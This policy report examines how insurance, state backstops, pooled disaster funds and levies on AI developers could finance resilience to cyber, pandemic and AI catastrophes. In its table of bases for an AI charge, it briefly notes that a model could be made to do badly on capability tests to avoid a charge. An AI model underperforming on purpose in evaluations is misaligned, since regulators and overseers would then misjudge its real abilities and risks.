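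In June 2017, Russian military hackers used an update to a Ukrainian accounting program to spread NotPetya, software that made infected computers unusable. It soon reached companies around the world, and the White House later put the damage at $10 billion. The US drug company Merck lost the use of about 40,000 computers and estimated its losses at $1.4 billion.

Merck claimed on its property insurance, but several insurers refused to pay, citing a clause that excluded hostile or warlike action by governments. In 2021 a New Jersey court ruled for Merck, finding that a reasonable client would understand the clause to apply only to traditional warfare and that insurers could have changed the wording. An appeals court agreed in 2023. Merck settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case.

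Insurers then changed their policy wording. From March 2023, Lloyd's required its members' standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Pain and Romanosky report that policies typically exclude losses from war and state-sponsored attacks, although some insurers cover hostile activity short of war. Most policies also exclude losses from failures of power, gas or telecommunications.

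These exclusions remove some of the most correlated losses, which keeps the rest of the cover affordable. In the example of 1,000 clients, excluding losses from the shared flaw would cut the price of a policy from $83,300 to $10,700. But a hospital that loses power because of an attack on the grid may receive nothing. It may also wait months to learn whether its policy covers the attack, because that can depend on whether a government ordered it. FDD wants war exclusions to apply only to major combat between states within a clear geographic boundary.

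### Exclusions for AI

Ordinary liability policies rarely mentioned AI, so insurers might have had to pay for harm they had never priced. *The coverage gap* reports that AIG, W.R. Berkley and Great American asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims. Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including in products that merely contain it. AIG said it did not plan to apply its exclusions immediately. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

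A broad AI exclusion could leave a client without cover for ordinary accidents. If a clinic's booking software uses AI and mixes up two patients, an insurer might refuse a claim it would have paid if a receptionist had made the mistake. Cyber policies offer broader cover for now. Swiss Re notes that they may already cover some AI-driven incidents, because an AI model can count as a computer system under their definitions.

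Exclusions can help resilience if they lead to separate, properly priced policies, which a few insurers have started to sell. But if clients go without cover, nobody collects claims data or checks how they use AI.

### Do insurers make their clients safer?

*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, presents cyber insurance as a model for AI. The article describes insurers that send applicants long questionnaires and charge less to those with good security, and calls this a central motive for many businesses to improve.

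Much of the supporting evidence comes from surveys by companies that sell security products. Pain and Romanosky cite one by Delinea in which about 96% of companies had bought at least one security product before insurers approved their cover. In another, by Sophos, 76% had invested more in their defences to apply for insurance. These surveys show that insurance leads companies to buy security products, but they don't show that those companies had fewer breaches.

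A stronger study, by Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen, used records from one of the largest US insurance brokers. It found that riskier firms were more likely to buy cover between 2019 and 2022. Insurers relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own security, although automated scans by outside companies may predict claims better. Small firms' scan scores had no meaningful effect on their premiums. Insurers managed their risk mostly by limiting how much cover they sold.

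Clients therefore have little financial reason to improve their security. Pain and Romanosky give the example of a firm that could save $10,000 on its premium by spending $100,000 on security, where the discount alone would not justify the spending. In the Gordon-Loeb model, a firm with full cover at a price that doesn't depend on its security would do best to spend nothing on security, since the insurer would bear every loss.

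Ning tested directly for this moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else will bear the loss. Firms did not become riskier after buying insurance, whether measured by security scores or incidents. One likely reason is that policies never cover the whole loss, leaving out damage to reputation and much of the managers' time. This result doesn't show that insurance made firms safer, though.

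Insurers' practical help may matter more than their prices. In March 2024 some of them warned clients about a flaw in Citrix software and explained how to install the patch. But in one survey that Pain and Romanosky cite, nearly a third of clients didn't know their policies included free security services. After an attack, lawyers sometimes discourage investigators from writing formal reports that could be used in court, so insurers and their other clients don't learn from it.

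FDD is more critical, saying that cyber insurance is failing to improve security because underwriting still relies on clients' own statements and insurers rarely hold clients to those statements when they make claims. An earlier inquiry by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, also found that insurers had done less to improve security than policymakers hoped. The evidence is consistent with a modest benefit for clients who follow their insurer's advice, but it doesn't support relying on insurance to set security standards for the whole economy.

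Insurers also free-ride on one another. An insurer with 5% of the market would get only about 5% of the savings from a search for flaws in shared software, so it has little reason to pay for the search on its own. Pain and Romanosky suggest that the industry help fund bounties for people who find such flaws. Even if insurers acted together, they would consider only insured losses, which are a small part of the total.

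### How US terrorism reinsurance works

The attacks of 11 September 2001 led insurers to stop covering terrorism, much as some now exclude AI. Congress responded in 2002 with a law that requires commercial property and liability insurers to offer terrorism cover and creates a state backstop, under which the federal government pays part of insured losses above a set level.

Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026) sets out the current terms. The Treasury secretary first has to certify an attack as terrorism, which requires losses above $5 million, and insured losses for the whole industry must exceed $200 million in the year. Each insurer then pays a deductible of 20% of its yearly premiums in the lines that the programme covers. The government pays 80% of the rest:

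federal payment = 0.8 × (insured loss − 0.2 × premiums).

An insurer with $1 billion of premiums and a $500 million loss pays the first $200 million. The government pays $240 million of the remaining $300 million, and the insurer pays the other $60 million, bringing its total to $260 million.

The government charges nothing for this protection in advance, but it recovers money afterwards through a surcharge on commercial policies across the country. The compulsory part is calculated by taking the smaller of total insured losses and an industry threshold ($53.3 billion for 2025), then subtracting the losses insurers covered themselves. The government must collect 140% of the difference. If the $500 million were the only insured terrorism loss that year, the difference would be $240 million and the surcharge would raise $336 million, which is $96 million more than the government had paid.

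For an attack of that size, the programme works like an expensive loan that policyholders repay. After a much larger attack, taxpayers could bear a lasting cost. If insured losses were $90 billion and insurers paid $40 billion, the compulsory surcharge would recover only about $18.6 billion of the government's $50 billion. The Treasury could choose to recover the rest. Neither insurers nor the government has to pay for losses above $100 billion in a year, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026).

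No attack has met the conditions for payment. The programme expires at the end of 2027, and both houses of Congress have voted to extend it to 2034. The House passed its bill by 373 votes to 15 in June 2026, and the Senate passed a different version on 28 September (Hemenway (2026), in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The House version would raise the minimum loss for certification to $10 million, starting in 2029. As of early October, the two houses still had to agree on one text.

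The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program would cover few harms from AI. The Treasury confirmed in 2016 that a cyberattack can qualify, but the attackers must be trying to coerce the public or influence the government. A ransomware attack carried out for money would not qualify, and neither would damage that an AI agent causes by accident.

An engineered pathogen released by terrorists could qualify, but insurers may exclude biological attacks if they exclude biological risks generally. The main exception is workplace injury insurance, which state laws require to cover biological attacks. The U.S. Treasury reports that some insurers voluntarily offer more coverage than the law requires, though probably much less of it in big cities, where one attack could hit many clients. The programme doesn't cover health or life insurance, so it would miss much of the cost of a pandemic.

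### Pool Re

Britain's equivalent collects money before an attack. After an Irish Republican Army bomb devastated part of the City of London in 1992, reinsurers withdrew from terrorism cover, and the government helped insurers set up Pool Re, a reinsurer that the insurers own jointly. Members pay premiums into its fund in exchange for terrorism cover. If a loss exhausted the fund, the government would lend Pool Re the money to pay the rest.

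| | US programme | Pool Re |
|---|---|---|
| Charge before an attack | None | Insurers pay premiums, and Pool Re pays the government for its guarantee |
| Government's exposure | Its share of insured losses up to $100 billion a year | No fixed limit, but Pool Re has to repay |
| Cyberattacks | Those certified as terrorism | Physical damage from cyberterrorism since 2018, but not lost data |

Pool Re has paid more than £600 million in claims without using the guarantee. It also buys over £2 billion of cover from private reinsurers, and in 2019 it arranged the first catastrophe bond for terrorism. A state scheme can therefore bring back private money that had left a market.

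Pool Re's limits on cyber cover matter more than its finances for most AI-assisted attacks. It could pay if terrorists used AI to overheat a factory's machines and start a fire, but it would not pay if they wiped the factory's records and stopped production for a month.

### The case for a cyber or AI backstop

FDD proposes a separate federal reinsurance programme for cyber risk. It would begin to pay when total losses across the industry passed a set level, whoever caused them. Insurers would bear a first layer of losses and a share of the rest, and the government's total liability would be capped. A surcharge after the event would repay the Treasury. Insurers would also have to share anonymised data on incidents and on the victims' defences, which could help establish how much risk a dollar of security removes.

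Such a programme could lower prices. In the earlier example, suppose the government pays everything above $100 million when one flaw hits all 1,000 clients, so the insurer no longer has to hold $1 billion in capital. If the government charges $9 million a year, enough to cover the average cost of its promise, each client pays $17,300 instead of $83,300. This saves money because a government can borrow after a disaster, while an insurer has to arrange its capital beforehand. Taxpayers still carry the risk of a very large bill.

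Allen (2026) extends the argument to AI in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a CSIS paper. One of its four proposals is a federal backstop for correlated AI losses, introduced in stages and modelled on the US system for nuclear accidents, which combines private cover with an industry pool. Allen says insurance could speed up the use of AI. If it did, the backstop would also expose more organisations to the same models, and part of the gain in protection would be lost.

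### The case against

A free guarantee can reward the concentration of risk that made it necessary. Suppose the insurer could spread its clients evenly over ten software suppliers, each with an independent 1% chance of a disastrous flaw. Its expected claims would stay the same, but it would rarely have to pay more than $100 million in a year. The price per policy would be:

| | No backstop | Free backstop above $100 million | Backstop at a fair price |
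|---|---|---|---|
| All clients use one supplier | $83,300 | $8,300 | $17,300 |
| Clients use ten suppliers | $16,700 | $16,300 | $16,700 |

An insurer without a state backstop has a strong reason to spread its clients across suppliers. If the state provides the backstop for free, cover is cheapest when all the clients share the same weakness, and each pays less than the expected loss of $10,000 because taxpayers bear the rest. Charging a fair price for the backstop removes the reward for concentrating risk, but leaves only a small advantage for spreading it. In practice, insurers can't choose freely among ten suppliers because three dominate the cloud, but they could still charge more to clients who have no alternative if their supplier fails.

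Setting a fair price requires data that insurers lack, which is why FDD prefers a surcharge after a catastrophe. The plan would still leave taxpayers with some risk, although FDD said in 2025 that it posed none. Clients may drop their cover when the surcharge arrives, and a second catastrophe could strike before they have repaid the cost of the first. A flat surcharge also makes careful firms pay for careless ones.

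Free government reinsurance can also crowd out private reinsurers, who can't compete with it. Insurance Journal (2005) reported the US Treasury's view that renewing the terrorism insurance programme unchanged would hinder the growth of private capacity. Congress has renewed the programme four times since 2002, while raising the private share of losses. The Congressional Research Service sees little apparent success in developing a long-term private replacement. Insurers collected an estimated $73.2 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2025 and paid the government nothing for its guarantee, although part of the premiums pays for the large losses insurers would bear themselves.

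The trigger for payment is hard to define. FDD's use of total losses across the industry avoids arguments about who attacked and why. But if the programme counts a year's losses, an unusually bad year of ordinary ransomware could trigger it, even though insurers are supposed to price that risk. If it counts single events, someone has to decide whether a hundred gangs exploiting one flaw over six months caused one event or a hundred. A trigger for AI liability would be even harder to define, because the harm from a faulty model might emerge over years and lead to claims under several kinds of policy.

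Market conditions also weaken the case for acting now. Prices have fallen for four years because insurers want to sell more cover than clients will buy, yet FDD blames high prices and limited cover on a shortage of capital. Cheaper cover hasn't persuaded most small businesses to buy any. FDD's programme would also cover only risks that insurers already accept, so a hospital harmed by an act of cyberwar would still have no claim. A backstop would be more useful if insurers had to offer broader cover in return, at a price that reflected the added risk.

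### The Jaguar Land Rover guarantee

Governments that refuse to promise help in advance may still give it after an attack. At the start of September 2025, a cyberattack forced the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover to shut down its systems, and production stopped for about five weeks. The trade press reported that the company had not finished buying cyber insurance before the attack. On 27 September, the British government announced that it would guarantee a commercial bank loan to the company of up to £1.5 billion, repayable over five years.

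The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British nonprofit that classifies major incidents, estimated that the attack cost the economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations, many of them suppliers and dealers. Ministers therefore had reason to act beyond helping one company. But the guarantee supported the carmaker's borrowing, so small suppliers had to wait for the money to reach them through new orders and faster payments.

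The guarantee was worth far less than £1.5 billion to the company, because the company has to repay the loan. If it borrowed an average of £750 million over the five years and the guarantee cut its interest rate by two percentage points, it would save £75 million. A company that expected such help would have less reason to buy insurance, though it would still have good reason to avoid a five-week shutdown. The retailer Marks & Spencer, which suffered a serious attack in April 2025, received about £100 million from its insurers and no state guarantee.

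Other large employers may now expect similar treatment, but small manufacturers have no reason to. A scheme agreed in advance could set a price, cover suppliers directly and require offline backups as a condition of support. Ministers had little time to negotiate these terms once the factories had stopped.

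## Pooled and contingent funds for catastrophes

In contingent financing, a government or aid agency arranges disaster funding in advance, to be paid out if a defined event occurs. Countries can also pool their money so that each can draw more after a disaster than it could have saved alone.

### Paying to prepare and paying to respond

Suppose a group of hospitals faces a 5% chance each year of a ransomware attack that would cost $50 million, mostly in cancelled treatment. Offline backups cost $1 million a year and would cut the loss from an attack to $10 million, reducing average losses by $2 million a year. An insurance policy that paid $40 million after an attack would cost at least $2 million a year, and it would only pass the financial loss to the insurer, so patients would still lose their appointments.

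Contingent money reduces harm if it arrives while a disaster is still growing. If cases of a disease double every week, a health ministry that gets its money four weeks late faces an outbreak 16 times as large. But the ministry can buy only what already exists. It can't hire epidemiologists whom nobody has trained or send samples to a laboratory that nobody has built. Fast money therefore helps most where earlier spending has produced the staff and facilities that a response needs.

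### Parametric triggers and basis risk

Ordinary insurers pay for proven losses, and inspecting the damage takes time. A parametric trigger releases money when a measured event passes a set value, regardless of how much the policyholder lost. The World Bank's *Case Study Jamaica 2026 Cat Bond* (2026) describes a $200 million bond that divides the island and the surrounding sea into 19 boxes, each with a threshold for a storm's central air pressure, which is lower in stronger storms. Jamaica's payout depends on the storm's path and pressure, so no one has to inspect the damage first.

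The weakness of this method is basis risk, the chance that the trigger doesn't match the actual loss. Suppose a severe drought strikes a country one year in ten. The trigger catches 80% of droughts and also fires by mistake in 2% of other years. The country has a 9.8% chance of a payout each year. It gets nothing in one out of five droughts, and about 18% of its payouts come in years without a drought. A looser trigger would miss fewer droughts but pay out more often, so it would cost more.

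### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

During the 2014 Ebola crisis in West Africa, the World Bank and its donors struggled to raise money quickly. In 2016 the Bank launched the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF) to help the poorest countries respond to outbreaks. In 2017 the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, said the PEF would pay out at the first case of the next Ebola outbreak. But the bonds behind it had a 386-page prospectus and weren't designed to pay that early, according to Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020).

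The PEF had a "cash window", from which a committee could release donors' money, and an "insurance window" with up to $425 million of cover from July 2017. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) divides the insurance into two classes:

| | Bonds | Swaps | Diseases covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | $225 million | $50 million | Pandemic flu; severe coronavirus outbreaks, for 16.67% of the class |
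| Class B | $95 million | $55 million | Coronaviruses, Ebola, Marburg, Lassa fever and two others |

The bonds were catastrophe bonds that paid out if an outbreak met set conditions. Under the swaps, insurers collected premiums and promised to pay if the same conditions were met. Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums for both.

An Ebola outbreak that began in eastern Congo in August 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, and the insurance paid nothing. The World Bank's Michael Bennett told Reuters reporter Strohecker that the bonds required a set number of cases or deaths in more than one country. Debt Justice's *Speculators make 13% despite Ebola crisis in DR Congo* reports that $90 million to $150 million would have become available if the outbreak had spread to a second country. This was a severe case of basis risk, because the payout depended on the disease spreading abroad and Congo's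 losses did not. The cash window did provide $50 million for this outbreak and $11.4 million for an earlier one in 2018.

For COVID-19, the insurance would pay only if:

- at least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began
- there were at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the World Bank
- at least two countries had 20 or more deaths each
- laboratories had confirmed more than 20% of cases
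- cases in the eligible countries were growing exponentially.

The last condition caused a further delay. An independent firm, AIR Worldwide, calculated growth from two weeks of data (31 March to 13 April 2020) and took three more days to report. By 17 April, 11 weeks after the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency, the outbreak had met every condition. The Bank allocated $195.84 million to 64 countries on 27 April, an average of about $3 million each, and finished transferring it by the end of September.

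The $195.8 million payout was the maximum for a coronavirus, made up of all $150 million of Class B and 16.67% of Class A. Bond investors lost $132.5 million, according to ProgramBusiness' *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million* (2020), so the swaps provided the remaining $63 million or so.

Critics object most to the timing. The Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank pandemic bond instrument fails in Covid-19 response* (2020) reports that Bodo Ellmers of the Global Policy Forum said the scheme was supposed to prevent pandemics but could pay only once one was under way. Jonas (2019), in *Pandemic bonds*, argued that the scheme drained potential resources from Congo and that, to attract investors, its designers had to make a payout less likely. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The World Bank's Early Support to Addressing COVID-19* called the money "small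 and not rapid". Countries also couldn't spend it on preparation, even if they bordered an infected country.

Defenders reply that the insurance paid $1.83 for each dollar of premium. Meenan, in *The future of pandemic financing*, notes that the payout exceeded all the public money invested in the facility. When the outbreak met the conditions for a payout, the poorest countries had reported only 4,653 cases, or 0.62% of the world total, so the money reached them fairly early, though they were doing little testing. GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet* accepts that the bond was badly designed but argues that a better one could work.

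The $1.83 depended a lot on luck. The cover ended in July 2020, so if the virus had appeared six months later, the 12-week rule alone would have prevented any payout. The critics' argument about timing is stronger, but an earlier trigger would have meant more frequent payouts and a higher premium. For small outbreaks, where early money helps most, donors are better off keeping cash ready than buying insurance. The World Bank didn't renew the insurance, and it closed the PEF in April 2021.

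### The Caribbean and African pools

In 2007, sixteen Caribbean governments started a shared insurer, now called CCRIF, which sells parametric cover for hurricanes, heavy rain and earthquakes. In its early years, members typically paid between $200,000 and $4 million a year, depending on their risk and how much cover they chose. African governments created African Risk Capacity (ARC), which has insured them since 2014, mainly against drought.

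| | CCRIF | ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions for joining | A premium based on the member's risk | A premium and an approved plan for using the money |
| Timing of payouts | Within about two weeks | After the growing season |
| Scale in 2025 | $1.44 billion of cover | $48.6 million of premiums |
| Recent payout | $91.9 million to Jamaica, 2025 | $5.5 million for Somalia, 2026 |

Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025. CCRIF paid $8 million on 3 November and promised most of the rest by 13 November, as Insurance Journal reported. Its total of $91.9 million was about 1% of the estimated $8.8 billion in physical damage. The pool is meant to provide cash for the first weeks, and Jamaica had arranged other money for later needs. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Jamaica after Hurricane Melissa* describes a plan in which the government covers frequent, small disasters from its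 own budget and loans, and insures against rare, severe ones. The plan made up to $662 million available, and the International Monetary Fund later added $415 million.

All CCRIF members renewed their cover in 2025 and five more joined, according to Captive International's *CCRIF reports record payouts in 2025*. The trade site Artemis counted 81 payouts worth $462 million in all, including the first one for Hurricane Melissa.

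ARC also started well. Mauritania, Niger and Senegal had paid a combined $8 million in premiums when ARC paid them $25 million after a drought, according to The Herald's *ARC to pay $25m in drought claims*. But in 2016 its model failed in Malawi, which had paid about $4.7 million for cover. Drought left more than six million Malawians in need of food aid, but the model estimated that only about 21,000 were affected, too few for a payout. ARC had assumed that farmers grew a slow-maturing maize, but most had switched to a faster-maturing variety that needed rain at different times. After a review, ARC corrected the assumption and paid $8.1 million in early 2017, about nine months after Malawi declared an emergency.

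A correct trigger doesn't guarantee fast help either. Ghana received a $2.86 million drought payout in 2024, officially handed over that December and meant for about 109,000 households, or $26 each (Acquah (2025), *Ghana gets USD 2.86m ARC Drought Insurance Payout to support farmers*). The money took seven months to reach the victims (Gale and Delaney (2026), *ARC to 'draw lessons' after Ghana payout takes seven months*). In Somalia, ARC sent more than a third of the 2026 payout through a charity network and the World Food Programme instead of the government (Musselwhite (2026), *Somalia secures $5.5m drought parametric payout from ARC*). Using several channels should reduce the risk that one slow office delays all the aid.

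Jain (2026) reports that ARC paid $21.4 million in claims in 2025, or 44 cents per dollar of premium, and made a record profit of $13.5 million. ARC has to save for years when many members have droughts, so one profitable year doesn't prove that it charges too much. But foreign donors help pay several members' premiums, which suggests that some governments can't afford the cover or don't think it is worth the full price.

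### Why hurricanes suit pools better than pandemics

A pool works best when disasters strike a few members at a time. Suppose 20 countries each have an independent 5% chance a year of a disaster that requires $50 million. A fund of $150 million could pay every claim in full in about 98% of years. If a pandemic hit all 20 at once, the fund would cover 15% of the $1 billion they needed. One hurricane can cross several islands, so hurricane losses aren't fully independent, but hurricanes don't hit the whole world in the same month.

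Hurricanes are also easier to measure than pandemics. Satellites and aircraft record a storm's path and strength within hours, and no government can change the result. Case counts depend on how much a government tests, and a government that fears travel bans may test less. Modellers have more than a century of hurricane records, but data on only a handful of modern pandemics.

The best time to pay is also earlier for a pandemic than for a hurricane. A hurricane passes in a day or two, so a pool can measure it before paying without making the storm worse, but a pandemic grows while everyone waits for proof that it is serious.

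### The Pandemic Fund

In 2022 the World Bank began hosting the Pandemic Fund, which finances preparation instead. It gives grants to poorer countries for laboratories, disease surveillance and health workers. The fund launched with $1.4 billion in pledges, against an estimated shortfall in preparedness funding of $10.5 billion a year (Devex's *Pandemic preparedness fund launches with $1.4 billion in pledges*). By June 2026, 28 governments and foundations had pledged nearly $3 billion, less than a third of one year's estimated shortfall. The fund had awarded $1.4 billion to 67 projects in 128 countries (The Pandemic Fund, 2026).

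The Fund calculates that each dollar it has granted has brought in another seven, with $4 billion of the total coming from the countries' own budgets. Some of that money would probably have gone to health systems anyway, so the real effect is smaller. Applications are also a poor measure of need, because countries ask for more when the money is free. For the first round, the Pandemic Fund's *Investment Case 2025-2027* (2024) reports requests of over $2.5 billion, while KFF's *The New Pandemic Fund* cites reports of over $7 billion.

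The Fund depends heavily on a few donors. In 2024 it tried to raise another $2 billion and had pledges of $982 million by the end of its main pledging event. The United States had promised up to $667 million (Ravelo, 2024, *US pledges $667M to the Pandemic Fund*). By June 2025, the Fund had received $1.73 billion, 40% of it from the United States and another 25% from the European Commission and Germany. The World Bank's *Pandemic Fund Trust Fund Financial Report* (2025) also lists $417 million in US pledges without a signed agreement, and no such pledges from other donors. US pledges need approval from Congress (KFF, 2024, *U.S. Pledges to Upcoming Multilateral Health Replenishments*). If Congress doesn't approve the $417 million, other donors are unlikely to replace it, since one projection suggests health aid could be more than 25% lower in 2030 than in 2024 (cited in Cullinan, 2026, *Financial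 Boost For Global Health On Sidelines Of UN General Assembly*).

The Fund was short of donations, and it also left much of the money it had unspent. By June 2025 it had approved $826 million for projects but transferred only $225 million of that, and it had another $975 million uncommitted. It committed a further $500 million in February 2026.

Early results show some signs of progress. The Pandemic Fund's *Strengthening Global Health Security* (2026) reports that in 52% of 31 tracked outbreaks, countries met the targets of detecting the disease within seven days, reporting it within one day and responding within another seven. The previous figure was 14%. But the two figures cover different outbreaks, and there is no comparison with countries outside the programme to show how much the grants contributed.

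In May 2026 the WHO declared an emergency over an Ebola outbreak in Central and Eastern Africa, caused by a virus with no vaccine. About two weeks later, the Pandemic Fund's board made up to $220.6 million available, much faster than the PEF had acted on COVID-19. But the Fund had no separate emergency account of that size. Up to $175.7 million of the money was redirected from preparation projects already under way, as allAfrica (2026) reported. The countries didn't lose all of that preparation, because laboratories and health workers can serve both preparation and emergency response. In September, Britain backed the Day Zero Financing Framework, a World Bank plan for pandemic financing, according to Newsroom America.

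### The EU's reserve of cyber experts

The European Union has a pooled emergency scheme for cyberattacks that provides expert help instead of cash. Under the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, signs contracts with private security companies in advance. National cyber authorities and EU institutions can then ask for help with a major incident. Some countries outside the EU can too, including Moldova and, since June 2026, Ukraine (European Commission's *EU provides cyber support to Ukraine against major attacks* (2026)). ENISA assesses each request individually instead of using a parametric trigger, so there is little basis risk, but a decision could take longer.

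Expert help is often more useful than money during a large attack, because every victim is trying to hire the same few specialists. The EU Cybersecurity Reserve also wastes little in a quiet year, because members can convert unused services into preparation, such as incident prevention (ENISA, *EU Cybersecurity Reserve*).

Its budget is only €36 million. At €1,500 a day, that would buy 24,000 days of an expert's time. If one flaw hit 1,000 hospitals, each could have 24 days, with nothing left for power companies or banks. The companies that supply the experts might also be busy with their private clients. The United States has a similar fund, which officials can use after declaring a significant cyber incident. In 2021, Congress set aside $100 million for it over five years.

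### What a fund for AI disasters would need

Attackers can read the rules of a fund for AI disasters and exploit them, a problem that hurricane pools don't have. Suppose a fund paid $20 million to any hospital group whose systems were down for 48 hours. A ransomware gang would know how much to demand and how long to keep the systems down, and the hospital would have little reason to finish its repairs in hour 47. It would help to raise the payout steadily, from nothing at 24 hours to $20 million at 72, because each extra hour would then add only about $417,000. Paying in repairs and replacement equipment, and banning the use of any money for ransoms, would leave less for a gang to collect.

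The choice of measurement matters as much as the payment rule:

| Possible trigger | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reported attacks | Known quickly | Victims can report more, and attackers can add cheap attacks |
| Insured losses across the industry | Hard to fake | Takes months and omits uninsured victims |
| Emergency patients sent elsewhere, as counted by ambulance services | Close to the real harm | Misses attacks on water, power or banks |
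| A new pathogen found by several independent laboratories | Early | Doesn't show whether the outbreak will spread |

No single trigger would cover all of these harms, so the fund could use several and also give a committee some cash to spend on disasters that the triggers miss. The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF) had a cash window of this kind, which funded the Ebola response in the Democratic Republic of Congo when the facility's bonds paid nothing.

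A catastrophe fund also needs sources of money that the disaster doesn't affect. After Hurricane Melissa, the Caribbean insurance pool CCRIF could draw on premiums from islands the storm had missed and on reinsurers elsewhere. A flaw in widely used software might affect every member at once, so the fund would have to use savings from earlier years or borrow against later ones. National governments can borrow most cheaply, as they would for a state backstop for insurers, and cyber catastrophe bonds could add a little. The savings should be in safe assets such as government bonds, because technology shares, like those the OpenAI Foundation holds, could fall in the same disaster. The disaster could also hurt AI developers' finances, so if they finance the fund, it would be safer to collect their money beforehand.

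The first payment shouldn't depend on who attacked or whether they used AI. A dispute over either question could delay the money for years, as a dispute over war exclusions delayed Merck's insurance money after NotPetya. Investigators may never learn whether a criminal wrote malware alone or with a model's help. The fund could pay according to the harm and leave attribution until it decides whom to ask for repayment. It would then also pay for some disasters that had nothing to do with AI, which would be good for hospitals but harder to justify to anyone who had agreed to cover only AI harms.

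Every member should also have a tested plan for spending the money, with contracts already signed. ARC requires a plan, but Ghana's seven-month delay suggests that an approved plan isn't enough.

Money for preparation needs its own account, or the first emergency will use it up. If members contributed $100 million a year, the fund could spend $60 million on preparation and save $40 million for emergencies until it had $200 million, which would take five years without a disaster. After that, the whole $100 million could go to preparation. If a disaster used some of the savings, the fund would set aside $40 million a year again until it had replaced them, and preparation would still receive $60 million.

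## Making AI developers pay for resilience

The companies that build the most capable models are the obvious contributors to a fund for AI disasters. They collect the income from a model, while other people bear much of the harm when it malfunctions or a criminal misuses it. A charge on developers could give them a reason to make their models safer, raise money for everyone else's defences, or do some of both.

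### Correcting incentives or raising money

The economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that a government could correct an externality by taxing whoever causes it. A Pigouvian charge on an AI model would equal the expected harm to outsiders that the developer doesn't already pay for:

charge = (1 − k)pL,

where p is the yearly chance of a disaster, L is the loss to outsiders and k is the share of that loss the developer would pay anyway, for example through lawsuits. Suppose a model has a 1% chance a year of causing $10 billion of harm, and its developer would pay none of it. A safeguard that costs $20 million a year would cut the chance to 0.2%. The table compares a Pigouvian charge with a flat levy of $60 million.

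| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Pigouvian charge | $100 million | $20 million |
| Developer's total cost under that charge | $100 million | $40 million |
| Flat levy | $60 million | $60 million |
| Developer's total cost under the levy | $60 million | $80 million |

The developer buys the safeguard under the Pigouvian charge, and the government's revenue falls to $20 million, whereas under the flat levy the developer skips it and the government collects $60 million. A charge that makes models safer can therefore leave little money for resilience. The $20 million also need not match what hospitals need to spend on their defences. The charge would improve the developer's incentives even if the government spent the money on roads.

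Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, draw the same distinction. They favour taxing something close to the harmful activity if the aim is to change behaviour, and something close to profits if the aim is to raise money. They also note that taxes have a political advantage in the United States, because the Senate can pass a tax bill by a simple majority but needs 60 votes for most other laws. Even a tiny levy could add substantially to the budgets of the agencies that oversee AI. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models, received at most $10 million for 2026. A levy of 0.01% on $100 billion of AI revenue would raise $10 million.

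### What to charge

Legislators could base the charge on the computing power used in training, revenue, the number of tokens (small pieces of text or other data) that models process, or tests of what a model can do.

| Base | Measurement | Ways to avoid it | Open-weight models | Foreign developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Fairly easy, from data-centre records | Train abroad, or stay just below a threshold | Reaches the developer before release | Reaches only those who train in the country |
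| Revenue | Easy for a pure AI company, hard for one that sells other things | Bundle AI with other products | Misses models that developers give away | Reaches sales to local customers |
| Tokens | Providers already count them | Redefine a token, or run models in-house | Misses models that people run themselves | Reaches sales to local customers |
| Assessed capability | Hard, since it needs reliable tests | Make the model do badly on the tests | Can add a surcharge for release | Works only where regulators can test the model |

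Training compute is a poor guide to danger, because a small model trained on biological data may be more dangerous than a large one that writes advertisements. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists compute as a possible base for a tax that encourages efficiency. But greater efficiency also lets more people build a dangerous model cheaply.

A fixed tax per token becomes a larger share of the price as tokens get cheaper. The AI Daily Brief relays the objection that token prices have fallen about 200-fold a year. At that rate, a tax of 10 cents per million tokens would go from 1% of a $10 price to twice the price within a year. Charging a percentage of the price avoids this. To answer the newsletter's other objection, that companies would switch to foreign providers, the tax would also have to cover what those providers sell to local customers.

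The company that sends the money to the government may not be the one that ends up poorer. The share of a sales tax that buyers bear is roughly

supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity),

where the elasticities measure how strongly sellers and buyers respond to price. If sellers respond three times as strongly, buyers bear 75%. For a Pigouvian charge, higher prices are part of the remedy, since they discourage risky use. For a resilience levy, they mean that a clinic below the cyber poverty line helps to pay for its own rescue. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, in Brookings' *The future of tax policy*, would apply token taxes to final consumers and exempt purchases by businesses. That would spare a private clinic, but it would also exempt a great deal of AI use.

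Of the possible bases for a charge, a model's assessed capability tracks the danger most closely. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a version of this, requiring developers to carry more insurance as their models gain dangerous abilities (Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*). However, a model that is good at finding software flaws also helps defenders, so a charge on that ability would make defence more expensive too. Since no single base suits both raising money and changing behaviour, a government could use a small percentage of revenue for the first and a separate capability charge, with discounts for proven safeguards, for the second.

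### Levies on oil, chemicals and finance

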